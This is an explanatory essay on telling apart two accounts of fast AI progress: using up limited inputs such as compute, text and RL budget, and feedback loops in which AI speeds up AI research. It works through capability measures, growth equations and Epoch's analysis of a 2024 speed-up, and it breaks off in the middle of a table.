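# How to tell whether fast AI progress comes from using up limited inputs or from AI improving AI

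## Limited inputs and feedback: the two explanations for rapid growth

In 2019 the best AI language models could do tasks that take a person a few seconds. By 2026 the best could finish many tasks that take a skilled professional several hours. Researchers offer two explanations for this rapid progress.

One explanation for rapid AI progress is that developers are using up limited inputs, such as the computing power ("compute") they can afford, the text that people have written, or the research ideas that are easiest to find. This kind of growth, a fuel-limited surge, slows as the inputs run low. The other explanation is that AI systems now help with the research that produces their successors, so each gain in ability brings the next one sooner. This is a feedback loop, a process whose output becomes its own input.

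Limited inputs and feedback can both drive growth at the same time, and for years they can produce the same curve, but they predict different futures. If using up limited inputs explains most of the growth, rapid progress will end at a date that depends on how large the stock of inputs is and how fast it is used. If feedback explains the growth and is strong enough, progress could keep accelerating even if nobody hired another researcher or bought another chip.

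### The ingredients of AI progress

A large language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, which developers set in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next fragment of a word in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right fragments more likely. Most of a model's knowledge about the world comes from this stage. Bigger models need more text.

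Reinforcement learning (RL) usually follows. The model tries tasks, often ones that a program can check, such as writing code that must pass a test or solving a mathematics problem with a known answer, and training strengthens whatever led to success. RL has driven large gains in coding and mathematics, but it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, gives the example of choosing a new research direction. An AI system that took over AI research would have to make such choices.

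A trained model also does better with more inference compute, the compute used to run it. It can reason for longer, try several answers and compare them, or run as many copies that divide the work.

The algorithms are the design of the network and the recipe for training it. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. As a simple measure, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute, so a laboratory that doubles its training compute and halves the compute its methods need for a given capability quadruples its effective compute. Improving algorithms takes researchers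 and experimental compute, which is the compute they use to test ideas before the final training run.

Text and affordable compute are the obvious candidates for limited inputs. Algorithms are the obvious place for feedback, since a capable model might do the intellectual work of finding them. In what Cunningham and colleagues call the core feedback loop, better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models find better algorithms. They also describe an economic loop, in which better models earn revenue that buys more chips, and they write that this loop is plainly running already within AI firms. But a firm that needs ever more chips to keep its pace still depends on an outside supply of them, so its growing revenue is weak evidence that AI is improving AI.

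### Two yardsticks

Telling whether progress is speeding up requires a scale to measure it on, and ordinary benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) make poor scales. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, they typically saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score near the maximum and the test can no longer distinguish between them.

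Epoch's answer is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index lists 41 of them. Models that have taken both an easy test and a hard one link the two, much as pupils who sit two exams allow an examiner to compare them. The statistical method does in fact come from educational testing. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and it chooses the values that best fit all the scores at once:

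expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. The benchmark's slope determines how fast scores change with capability around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI.

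Epoch sets the scale's position and unit by convention, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores about 126. It solved 92 per cent of a set of school-level word problems and 1 per cent of a mock version of a hard American mathematics contest. GPT-5 solved 87 per cent of the contest problems at its medium setting.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, presents the method as a way to detect sudden accelerations, including any that came from automated AI research. However, the index has no natural unit. The essay *General capability* compares it to IQ, where the statistical model sets the spacing between scores, so a ten-point gain near the bottom may not equal one near the top. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model can do useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real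 work?*, gave tasks from Epoch's own office to six models, including the two that lead the index, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

The other main yardstick does have a natural unit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one very slow attempt does not dominate the average. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve of each model's chance of success against task length. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

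In the AXRP interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, one of the METR researchers behind the measure, gives examples of the tasks. Guessing from a few file names which file holds a password takes a person seconds. Writing a short script to process a small data table takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. Repairing a neural network after someone has scrambled its internal representation of words takes a machine-learning engineer about eight hours.

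A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, and the model itself usually finishes them much faster. The people METR timed came to each task without prior context, like a new hire, so such a model can't stand in for an experienced employee for two hours. A single horizon figure also doesn't show how much results vary among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on roughly a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

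The bigger worry in reading acceleration off the chart is that equal multiples of time are not equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that, between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI than shorter ones. So a model can go from three minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. A spell of fast growth on the chart may partly reflect models moving through this easier range. The task times are also uncertain, because METR had no valid human timing for 29 per cent of the tasks and relied on an expert's figure. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend itself.

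Long time horizons are also hard to measure. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable on the task set it used until the autumn of 2026. As that set saturated, small choices in the analysis mattered more. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent and older models' by less. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, updates METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America, it adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

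### How long a stock lasts

The arithmetic of a fuel-limited surge is short. Suppose that use of some input multiplies by a fixed factor every year. After t years, use equals current use times that factor to the power t. Setting this equal to the limit and taking logarithms gives

time left = ln(limit / current use) / ln(yearly growth factor)

The formula suits an input that a single training run needs all at once, such as the largest body of text or the largest block of compute that one project can obtain. If the limit is 100 times current use and use grows 4x a year, use reaches the limit in ln(100)/ln(4), or about 3.3 years. Doubling the limit adds only six months.

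Analysts can therefore disagree by a factor of two about how much of an input is available with little effect on the date developers reach the limit. The growth rate matters much more. If use grows 2x a year, the same hundredfold headroom lasts 6.6 years. Developers also get little warning, since those whose use grows 4x a year are using only one sixteenth of the limit two years before they reach it.

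RL is a good example of such a stock. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's figures from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024. It forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizable fraction of compute spending. Because a share can't exceed 100 per cent, a developer that spends one per cent of its training compute on RL can multiply that amount by at most a hundred through reallocation alone. If the share quadrupled each year, it would reach that limit in the same 3.3 years, and after that RL compute could grow only as fast as total training compute.

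In the formula, growth continues at full speed until it reaches the limit. In practice, a scarce input becomes expensive before then, and developers look for substitutes. Real growth would therefore probably slow earlier and more gradually, and a good substitute could move the limit.

### Feedback, from Good's argument to "recursive self-improvement"

The clearest current example of an AI feedback loop comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR had unusual access to the company's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase.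 Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The idea that AI could improve AI is much older than the evidence for it. The British mathematician I. J. Good set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

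The word "unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose the machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent better, the successor manages a further 5 per cent, and each later gain is half the size of the last. Every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, but the total improvement never exceeds about 21 per cent. Whether an explosion follows depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find compared with how quickly the machines become better at finding them, a comparison that Good's argument leaves out. Cunningham and colleagues raise the same objection and add that an input the machine cannot supply for itself, such as compute for experiments, may limit the loop.

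Much of the confusion in this debate comes from running three claims together.

- **Some feedback exists.** This is close to trivial. Engineers have long used computers to design computers, and Cunningham and colleagues note that most technologies feed back into their own development in some way.
- **Feedback sustains acceleration unaided.** Self-sustaining acceleration means that progress keeps speeding up while outside inputs (people, compute, data) stay constant. In the simplest models this requires that a one per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency lift the rate of further improvement by more than one per cent.
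- **Capability grows without limit.** Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for the case in which capability reaches infinity in finite time. No physical system can do that. The phrase is useful only as a description of a curve's path before some limit stops it.

A doubling of pace like the one METR reported at Anthropic supports the claim that feedback exists and is sizable. It does not establish self-sustaining acceleration, because the company's compute and staff were not held constant during that time. Full automation of research would not guarantee it either, since a laboratory could hand all its research to AI and still slow down if good ideas became scarce faster than its AI researchers improved.

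The term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) blurs these distinctions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, popularised, and may have coined, the term in works from 2001 and 2008 that extended Good's argument. In a note for METR, two co-authors of the economics paper sorted its current uses and gave up on it as a technical term. Some people, including the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply it to any feedback in which a model's abilities help improve models. The researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reserve it for research that AI carries out entirely on its own.

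A single news story can use two of these meanings. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) uses RSI to mean AI "contributing to speeding up" AI research, which Anthropic said it was already seeing. The same article reports Clark's prediction that by the end of 2028 a person will probably be able to tell an AI system to make a better version of itself and leave it to do so. Evidence that AI speeds up research is not evidence that it can do all of it. Anthropic may have observed the early stages of what Clark was forecasting, but a reader could easily assume from the article that it had.

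Other writers draw different distinctions. *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* separates an "easy" form, in which AI researchers replace human ones and build new systems, from a "hard" form, in which a system redesigns itself and keeps its memories and goals. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that terms such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" are used for very different aims, from a model that revises its own answer to one that conducts research. Evidence that a model can revise its own answer has almost no bearing on whether AI progress can sustain itself.

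AI can also improve AI by using up a limited input, which makes the two explanations harder to distinguish. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. If today's kernels reach half the chip's possible speed, an AI system that rewrites them can at most double it. During that work, AI is speeding up AI and the gains may be rapid, but they stop once the kernels reach the chip's limit. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt.

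### Three curves that start alike

An example shows how long different growth processes can look alike. Three quantities start at 1, and each initially grows at a rate that would double it every period. The first follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped path that levels off at 1,000. The second grows exponentially. The third grows slightly faster than exponentially, according to dy/dt = ln 2 · y^1.05, so its growth rate rises slowly as y increases.

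| Curve | Start | After 3 periods | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | 1 | 7.9 | 31 | about 506 |
| Exponential | 1 | 8 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Slightly faster than exponential | 1 | 9.0 | 45 | about 4,970 |

After five periods the logistic curve is only 3 per cent below the exponential, even though the exponential will pass 1,000 within another five periods and the logistic curve never will. Only the fastest of the three curves would, in theory, reach infinity in finite time, after about 29 periods. Over the first five, it looks like an exponential with a doubling time about 9 per cent shorter.

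A difference of that size could easily go unnoticed in real data. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with different treatments of the human timings, and doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. This supports the broad trend, but either of the other two curves could still easily fit. A ceiling is even harder to detect. METR does not fit a logistic curve to its time horizons because the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings.

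## What growth models predict for each pattern

Progress from using up limited inputs and progress from AI improving AI can follow the same curve for years but respond very differently to the same event, such as a year in which a laboratory hires nobody and buys no chips. Growth models describe both processes in equations, which show what observations would tell them apart. Researchers have measured few of the numbers in these equations well, so the models are more useful for working out what to look for than for forecasting dates.

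### The Jones equation

Most models of AI progress start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe innovation in a whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. If A is algorithmic efficiency and L is the amount of research labour, then

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is how fast efficiency improves, and δ is the productivity of a researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers improve algorithms only 62 per cent faster. The exponent β is positive and allows for ideas becoming harder to find.

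Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ · L^λ · A^(−β). This rate falls as A rises, unless L grows fast enough to compensate. Growth is steady when efficiency (A) grows λ/β times as fast as research labour (L).

Suppose that λ and β both equal 1 and that laboratories triple their research labour every year. Efficiency then also triples every year. If the laboratories stop hiring, efficiency keeps rising, but by the same absolute amount each year. After one year it is 2.1 times its level when hiring stopped, instead of three times, and after three years it is 4.3 times that level, instead of 27. Exponential growth in efficiency here depends on continued growth in research labour, and growth slows within a year after hiring stops.

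### When feedback sustains itself

In the Jones equation, people do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues add AI capability, C, which rises with algorithmic efficiency and training compute and helps researchers find further improvements. In their model, a gain in efficiency both changes how hard the next discovery is and speeds up the search for it by making models more capable.

The strength of each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input. Elasticities multiply along a chain. If one per cent more efficiency raises capability by 0.8 per cent, and each one per cent of capability speeds up improvement by 0.5 per cent, the loop through capability contributes 0.4. The total is

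total elasticity = direct effect of A on dA/dt + (effect of A on C × effect of C on dA/dt)

The growth rate of efficiency is dA/dt divided by A, so it goes up when a one per cent rise in A comes with a rise of more than one per cent in dA/dt. With outside inputs constant, progress therefore keeps accelerating as long as the total elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A exceeds one. The choice of capability scale cancels out of the product that gives this elasticity, so it doesn't matter here that the ECI has no natural unit.

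The direct effect in the Jones equation is 1 − β. If β is 0.7, the direct effect is 0.3, and a loop that adds 0.4 brings the total to 0.7. Efficiency then keeps rising, but its growth rate halves with each tenfold gain. At a total of exactly one, growth is exponential, but any small change in the total makes the growth rate rise or fall over time. If the loop doubles in strength, the total reaches 1.1 and the growth rate rises by about 26 per cent with each tenfold gain. This acceleration is self-sustaining but slow, because efficiency would have to rise a thousandfold before its growth rate doubled.

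Feedback too weak to sustain itself still speeds up progress while laboratories are adding researchers and chips. If inputs grow at a constant rate, the steady growth rate of efficiency is proportional to 1 / (1 − total elasticity). Raising the total elasticity from 0.3 to 0.7 eventually makes progress 2.3 times as fast, but progress would still slow if the inputs stopped growing. Feedback of this strength could easily produce the doubling of pace that METR reported at Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration puts current feedback below the self-sustaining threshold, though strengthening.

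Full automation is the simplest case. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) explains that if AI systems do all the research, research labour equals the compute that runs them multiplied by their efficiency. Substituting this for L in the Jones equation changes the exponent on A to 1 + λ − β, which exceeds one when λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, which researchers try to estimate from past growth in efficiency and effort. If compute is constant, progress accelerates when this ratio exceeds one.

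But efficiency in this calculation only increases the number of copies of the same researcher. Ord points out that it therefore models an explosion in labour, with no gain in intelligence. He treats it as something of a lower bound because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Bottlenecks

Elasticities can fall when one input runs short, and how far they fall depends on whether other inputs can replace it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, treat AI research as a combination of thinking and compute for experiments. If research needs both in fairly fixed proportions, a laboratory with a million AI researchers and no extra chips would be unable to test most of its ideas. They tried to estimate how well one input replaces the other, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

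Human labour could be a bottleneck too. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that the standard model counts research labour in interchangeable units. This implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead splits research into many complementary tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work each unit of compute does on those tasks.

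Self-sustaining acceleration then requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. Efficiency gains alone supply more AI labour for tasks that AI can already do, but progress is still limited by the tasks that need people. Under Tadepalli's assumption about how easily tasks substitute for one another, unlimited AI labour could raise research output only about sixfold if AI could do half the tasks, and roughly 370-fold if it could do 90 per cent of them. Capability gains alone aren't enough either, because they spread the same compute over more tasks without adding labour.

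In this model, progress can accelerate even if the human share of tasks keeps shrinking without ever reaching zero. Tadepalli's simulations, which allow for uncertainty in each estimate, produced self-sustaining acceleration 49 per cent of the time. But the model covers only whether AI can replace human thinking in research. It leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it can't resolve Whitfill and Wu's worry.

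Better algorithms may also need more compute to raise capability. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. If compute stops growing, capability soon stops rising too, however many better algorithms AI discovers. They also give a reason to doubt this. Laboratories may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were expanding their compute, and with a fixed supply of chips they would have good reason to look for other kinds.

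### When progress pays for its own compute

So far, compute has been an outside input. Cunningham and colleagues add the economic loop to their model by letting capability raise economic output, which pays for more data and more compute to train models, run experiments and operate AI researchers. Output can mean a country's GDP or a single firm's revenue.

One of these loops works even if algorithms never improve. Suppose that one per cent more training compute raises a firm's AI capability by 0.6 per cent, and that one per cent more capability raises its revenue by 2 per cent. One per cent more compute then raises revenue by about 1.2 per cent. If the firm's purchases of compute rise in proportion to its revenue, its stock of compute grows at an accelerating rate.

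Compute is then partly a product of earlier progress, so any estimate of when a developer will run out of it has to allow for a changing limit. A single firm can buy more chips without much effect on their price, but the whole industry can do so only if factories and power supplies also grow. AI laboratories also fund most of their spending with investors' money, as Cunningham and colleagues note, so the loop currently depends on investors' expectations, which could collapse even while the technology is still improving.

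Loops can also run between fields of research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that make each other more productive. If software and chip design each had a total elasticity of 0.8 with respect to their own progress, either one alone would slow down. If each also had an elasticity of 0.3 with respect to the other's progress, a one per cent advance in both would speed up improvement in both by 1.1 per cent, and together they would accelerate. The test for any number of linked sectors uses the dominant eigenvalue of the table of elasticities, which measures how strongly the network amplifies its own growth.

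In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of research in other sectors led to explosive growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this growth if automation spreads fast enough, but the finding depends heavily on that condition. Forethought, a research organisation, estimates the chance that each of three loops could sustain accelerating progress by itself once AI has automated AI research. It puts the chance at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. These figures are judgements supported by qualitative arguments. The two hardware loops involve building machines and factories, so they would probably take much longer to have an effect than the software loop.

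Researchers testing for self-sustaining acceleration should therefore say what they hold constant. A test with a fixed supply of chips examines only the software loop. Even if progress slowed in that test, it could still accelerate if AI helped make more chips.

### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by how many further infections each infection causes. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes AI research in a similar way, with a number that compares the feedback from each improvement with the growing difficulty of research:

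R = (potential gain × share that survives) / rate at which research gets harder

The potential gain is how much a better AI would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way. Some of that gain is lost before the next model, for instance because AI-written code fails its tests or reviewers can't keep up. Suppose a small step in capability could raise research productivity by 8 per cent and half of that gain survives, but the step also lowers productivity by 7 per cent by using up easy ideas. R is then 4/7, or 0.57, and the benefit of any one improvement fades over later development cycles. If the whole gain survived, R would be 8/7, or 1.14, and each improvement would lead to a slightly larger one in the next cycle. In the Jones equation with β at 0.7, the total elasticities are 0.7 in the first case and 1.1 in the second.

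R does not depend on the speed of progress. In Burtsev's simplest model, a laboratory that triples its research effort gets the feedback three times as fast, but it also uses up easy ideas three times as fast, so R stays the same. Fast growth therefore does not show that R is above one, because enough money could produce it with an R of 0.57. R can also be above one when growth is slow. If research gets harder at a continuous rate of 50 per cent a year, a cycle lasts half a year and R is 1.1, a small advantage takes about 18 years to double, which is too slow to notice on a benchmark chart.

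Even with a much larger R, progress can't be arbitrarily fast, because an improvement speeds up research only after developers have built it into a new system. Burtsev considers half a year a plausible delay. With an R of 1.5, each half-year cycle multiplies an advantage by at most 1.5, so doubling it takes at least ln(2)/ln(1.5), or about 1.7 cycles, which is about ten months. Extra researchers and chips can bring a laboratory closer to this limit, but exceeding it requires a shorter cycle or a higher R.

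R can also fall if a research approach has a limit. As progress nears that limit, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows without bound while the feedback gain stays finite, so R falls towards zero and the self-amplifying feedback ends.

Burtsev's scenarios show how much such an episode can speed up progress. Without feedback, the model reaches a threshold representing broadly competent AI after 24 years. In one scenario with feedback, it reaches that threshold after about 13 years, even though R starts below one, rises only slightly above it, and drops back well before the threshold is reached. In another, R never reaches one, but feedback still brings a much higher threshold forward from year 96 to year 74. Burtsev chose the strength of feedback, the thresholds and the position of the limit for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. But the scenarios show why a future slowdown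 would not prove that limited inputs had driven all the earlier growth, since it could equally be the end of a real feedback episode.

### Growth spurts and stacked S-curves

Feedback can also stall when AI improves only part of a job. Cunningham and colleagues consider two necessary processes whose compute requirements add together. If each needs one unit of compute and AI cuts one requirement by a factor of 100, the total falls from 2 units to 1.01, an overall gain of 1.98x. A tenfold cut already gives 1.82x, and a millionfold cut would still give just under 2x.

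Someone who measured only the improved process would see rapid acceleration. Overall efficiency would grow faster for a while, then stall until AI also began to speed up the other process. Benjamin Jones (2025), who is not the economist behind the Jones equation, makes the same point about research in general, where AI's effect depends on the share of tasks it does, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest boosts where results are easy to check, as in making a finished model run faster, and smaller ones in designing new network architectures. Evidence that AI speeds up the first kind of work is therefore weak evidence that it speeds up the second.

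A series of spurts can look like one long exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) models capability as the product of several technologies, each of which follows its own S-curve. On a logarithmic chart, a product becomes a sum, so each technology adds to the slope until about its midpoint and then levels off. The total keeps rising while other technologies are still growing steeply. Its slope drops a little each time one of them matures, and the curve flattens after the last midpoint.

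One paper fits a growth model with two S-shaped curves to METR's time horizons for 15 leading AI models released up to November 2025. One curve represents base models, and the other represents the reasoning ability that later training adds. The fitted base-model curve passes its midpoint in November 2024, and the reasoning curve is projected to reach its midpoint in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026, then levels off.

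Ge and colleagues offer this plateau as a plausible alternative to continued exponential growth. They acknowledge that their model has more adjustable parameters than METR's and that they had no later data to test it on. The forecast now looks doubtful, because the faster pace that METR found at Anthropic in October 2026 is hard to reconcile with a plateau that began in the summer.

The failure of one forecast does not rule out stacked S-curves, because another technology may have started its own steep phase. Burtsev's model also allows a field to go through several separate episodes of feedback, since a new architecture or training method both moves the limit outward and raises R. The source of new paradigms then matters more than the shape of any single curve. Paradigms are one more limited input if people find them at roughly the old rate, but the stack of curves is itself a feedback loop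 if AI systems find them and the gaps between them shrink.

### How long each cycle takes

The Jones equation treats progress as continuous, so every improvement starts to help immediately. In reality, developers must design, train and release a model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and argues that models of AI progress have neglected it.

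In the continuous equation, if the total elasticity stays above one by a fixed margin, capability reaches infinity on a particular date, which mathematicians call a singularity. This can't happen if every cycle takes at least some minimum time, because only a finite number of cycles fit in before any date, and each one adds a finite amount. Growth can still be faster than exponential.

Ord illustrates the point with a 1985 example from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. Suppose that AI systems design faster chips and then run on them. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes half a year, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, growth stops accelerating after the fourth doubling and becomes a steady exponential, with speed growing sixteenfold every year.

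A singularity requires the times of all the cycles to add up to a finite total, so shorter cycles are not always enough. If the first cycle takes one year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, the total grows without limit and there is no singularity. Capability must also grow without bound, though the gain per cycle can shrink.

Generation times vary enormously. Ord estimates that redesigning the software around a model takes seconds, improving pretraining takes months, and replacing today's most advanced chip-making technology takes decades. The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly. He suggests a likely sequence for an explosion:

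1. Progress is exponential at a speed set by human researchers.
2. AI does more of the work and shortens the cycles, so the growth rate rises.
3. The cycles reach their minimum length, and growth settles into a faster exponential.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

In this sequence the growth rate rises only in the second phase. Progress in the third phase would look like a steady exponential, much as in the first, even though AI would be doing all the research. A lack of acceleration therefore can't rule out feedback. The third phase also isn't necessarily safe or gentle. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, a decade of progress would still happen in a year.

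Ord also argues that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on how the loop behaves at every higher level of capability. For example, if monthly growth is 10 per cent, then 20, then 30, and keeps rising by ten points a month, capability outgrows every exponential but never reaches infinity. A measured elasticity above one is still evidence of continued acceleration, though limited.

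Some measures could reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord compares METR's time horizon to the average time between failures in an engineering system. An infinite horizon would mean that a model did the kinds of task in METR's test, of any length, without mistakes. It would not mean that the model was infinitely intelligent or that it matched people at other work.

### Telling the patterns apart

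The most direct test would be to stop adding people, compute and data, and see whether progress slowed. No laboratory is likely to do this on purpose while competing with others, though a chip shortage might provide a partial test. Even then, researchers would have to wait for an answer, because with a total elasticity of 0.9, efficiency can grow tenfold before its growth rate falls by 21 per cent, and noisy data could easily hide that change.

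The order of events is another clue. If feedback causes a speed-up, AI should become more useful in research roughly one development cycle before progress quickens. If fuel causes it, an increase in compute, data or staff should come first. The economic loop makes the order harder to interpret, because better models help pay for the next increase in compute.

Uneven progress across fields is weaker evidence, because both explanations predict much of the unevenness that people already see. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter for the economy. AI needs only the narrow ones to improve AI, so algorithms could improve at an accelerating rate while most other abilities lagged behind. But a surge from more reinforcement learning would also produce its largest gains in a few fields, such as coding and mathematics.

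A one-off improvement, such as a published algorithm that one laboratory adopts before its rivals, gives a cleaner comparison. The laboratory's lead should shrink over later cycles if R is below one and widen if R is above one. In practice, rivals copy each other, and Burtsev shows that a network of laboratories can amplify improvements even if none could do so alone. A lead that disappears through copying therefore doesn't show that R is below one for the industry as a whole.

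| What to observe | Fuel-limited surge | Feedback below the threshold | Self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth when outside inputs stay constant | Slows soon | Slows more gradually | Speeds up until a bottleneck, minimum cycle time or ceiling intervenes |
| Gain per development cycle | Depends on how much extra input the cycle uses | Exceeds what extra inputs explain, but each improvement adds less to the next | Each improvement adds more to the next, even without extra inputs |
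| Order of events | Compute, data or staff increase before progress quickens | AI becomes more useful in research, while growth still depends on rising inputs | AI becomes more useful in research, then progress quickens without extra inputs |
| Cycle length | No steady shortening without extra inputs | May shorten as AI takes over some steps | Likely to shorten until it reaches a minimum |
| Spread across domains | Depends on the input: broad for pretraining compute, narrower for RL | Largest in research tasks that are cheap to check | May remain narrow unless gains spill over to other abilities |
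| Response to a new input or paradigm | A new S-curve that later flattens | A temporary speed-up whose relative advantage fades | An advantage that grows over later cycles until the new limit is near |

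## What the capability curves show

Outsiders can follow test scores from one model to the next, though they can't hold a laboratory's staff and chips fixed to see whether progress slows. The scores leave little doubt that progress sped up in 2024. The shape of the growth since then is much less certain, and knowing it would help to tell whether progress comes from using up limited inputs or from AI improving AI.

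### The bend in 2024

Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. The analysis covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, but the trend is based on only the 17 that set a record when they came out.

Epoch's analysts compared a straight line through the records with a line that bends once. They tried 5,000 dates for the bend, and 8 April 2024 gave the smallest errors. Allowing a bend can never make the fit worse, so they also compared the lines on AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that penalise extra adjustable numbers. The bent line scored better on both, though not by a huge margin. On BIC, the stricter of the two, the odds in its favour were about six to one. Across 2,000 random samples drawn from the records, it scored better about 80 per cent of the time on BIC and 90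 per cent on AIC.

The size of the speed-up is less certain than its existence. The best estimate is a factor of 1.85, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.3 to 3.1. The bend could fall anywhere between March 2023 and August 2024. In this first study, Epoch did not compare a line with one bend to a smooth exponential, so the result can't show whether progress sped up once or had been speeding up gradually.

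The slower line before the bend also averages two very different periods. On Epoch's scores, the record rose by about 22 points in the 15 months between DeepMind's Gopher, in December 2021, and GPT-4, in March 2023. That is 17 points a year, slightly above the average of about 15 after the bend. Over the next 13 months, the record rose by less than two points. Scores from before 2023 are very rough (Gopher's interval runs from 82 to 110), so the early pace is weak evidence. Still, the 2024 speed-up looks partly like the end of an unusually slow year, and a chart that begins with GPT-4 will show a sharper acceleration than one that begins with Gopher.

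### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is a harder test, because it judges each curve by how well the curve predicts data held back from the fitting. It fits eight curves to each of four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combination of several mathematics benchmarks, and results from WeirdML, a coding benchmark.

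| Curve | Score y at time t | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | A constant pace |
| Two separate lines | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump, a new constant pace, or both |
| Line with an optional bend | Straight, or with one breakpoint | At most one lasting change of pace |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | A pace that rises ever more slowly |
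| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | A pace that rises by the same amount each year |
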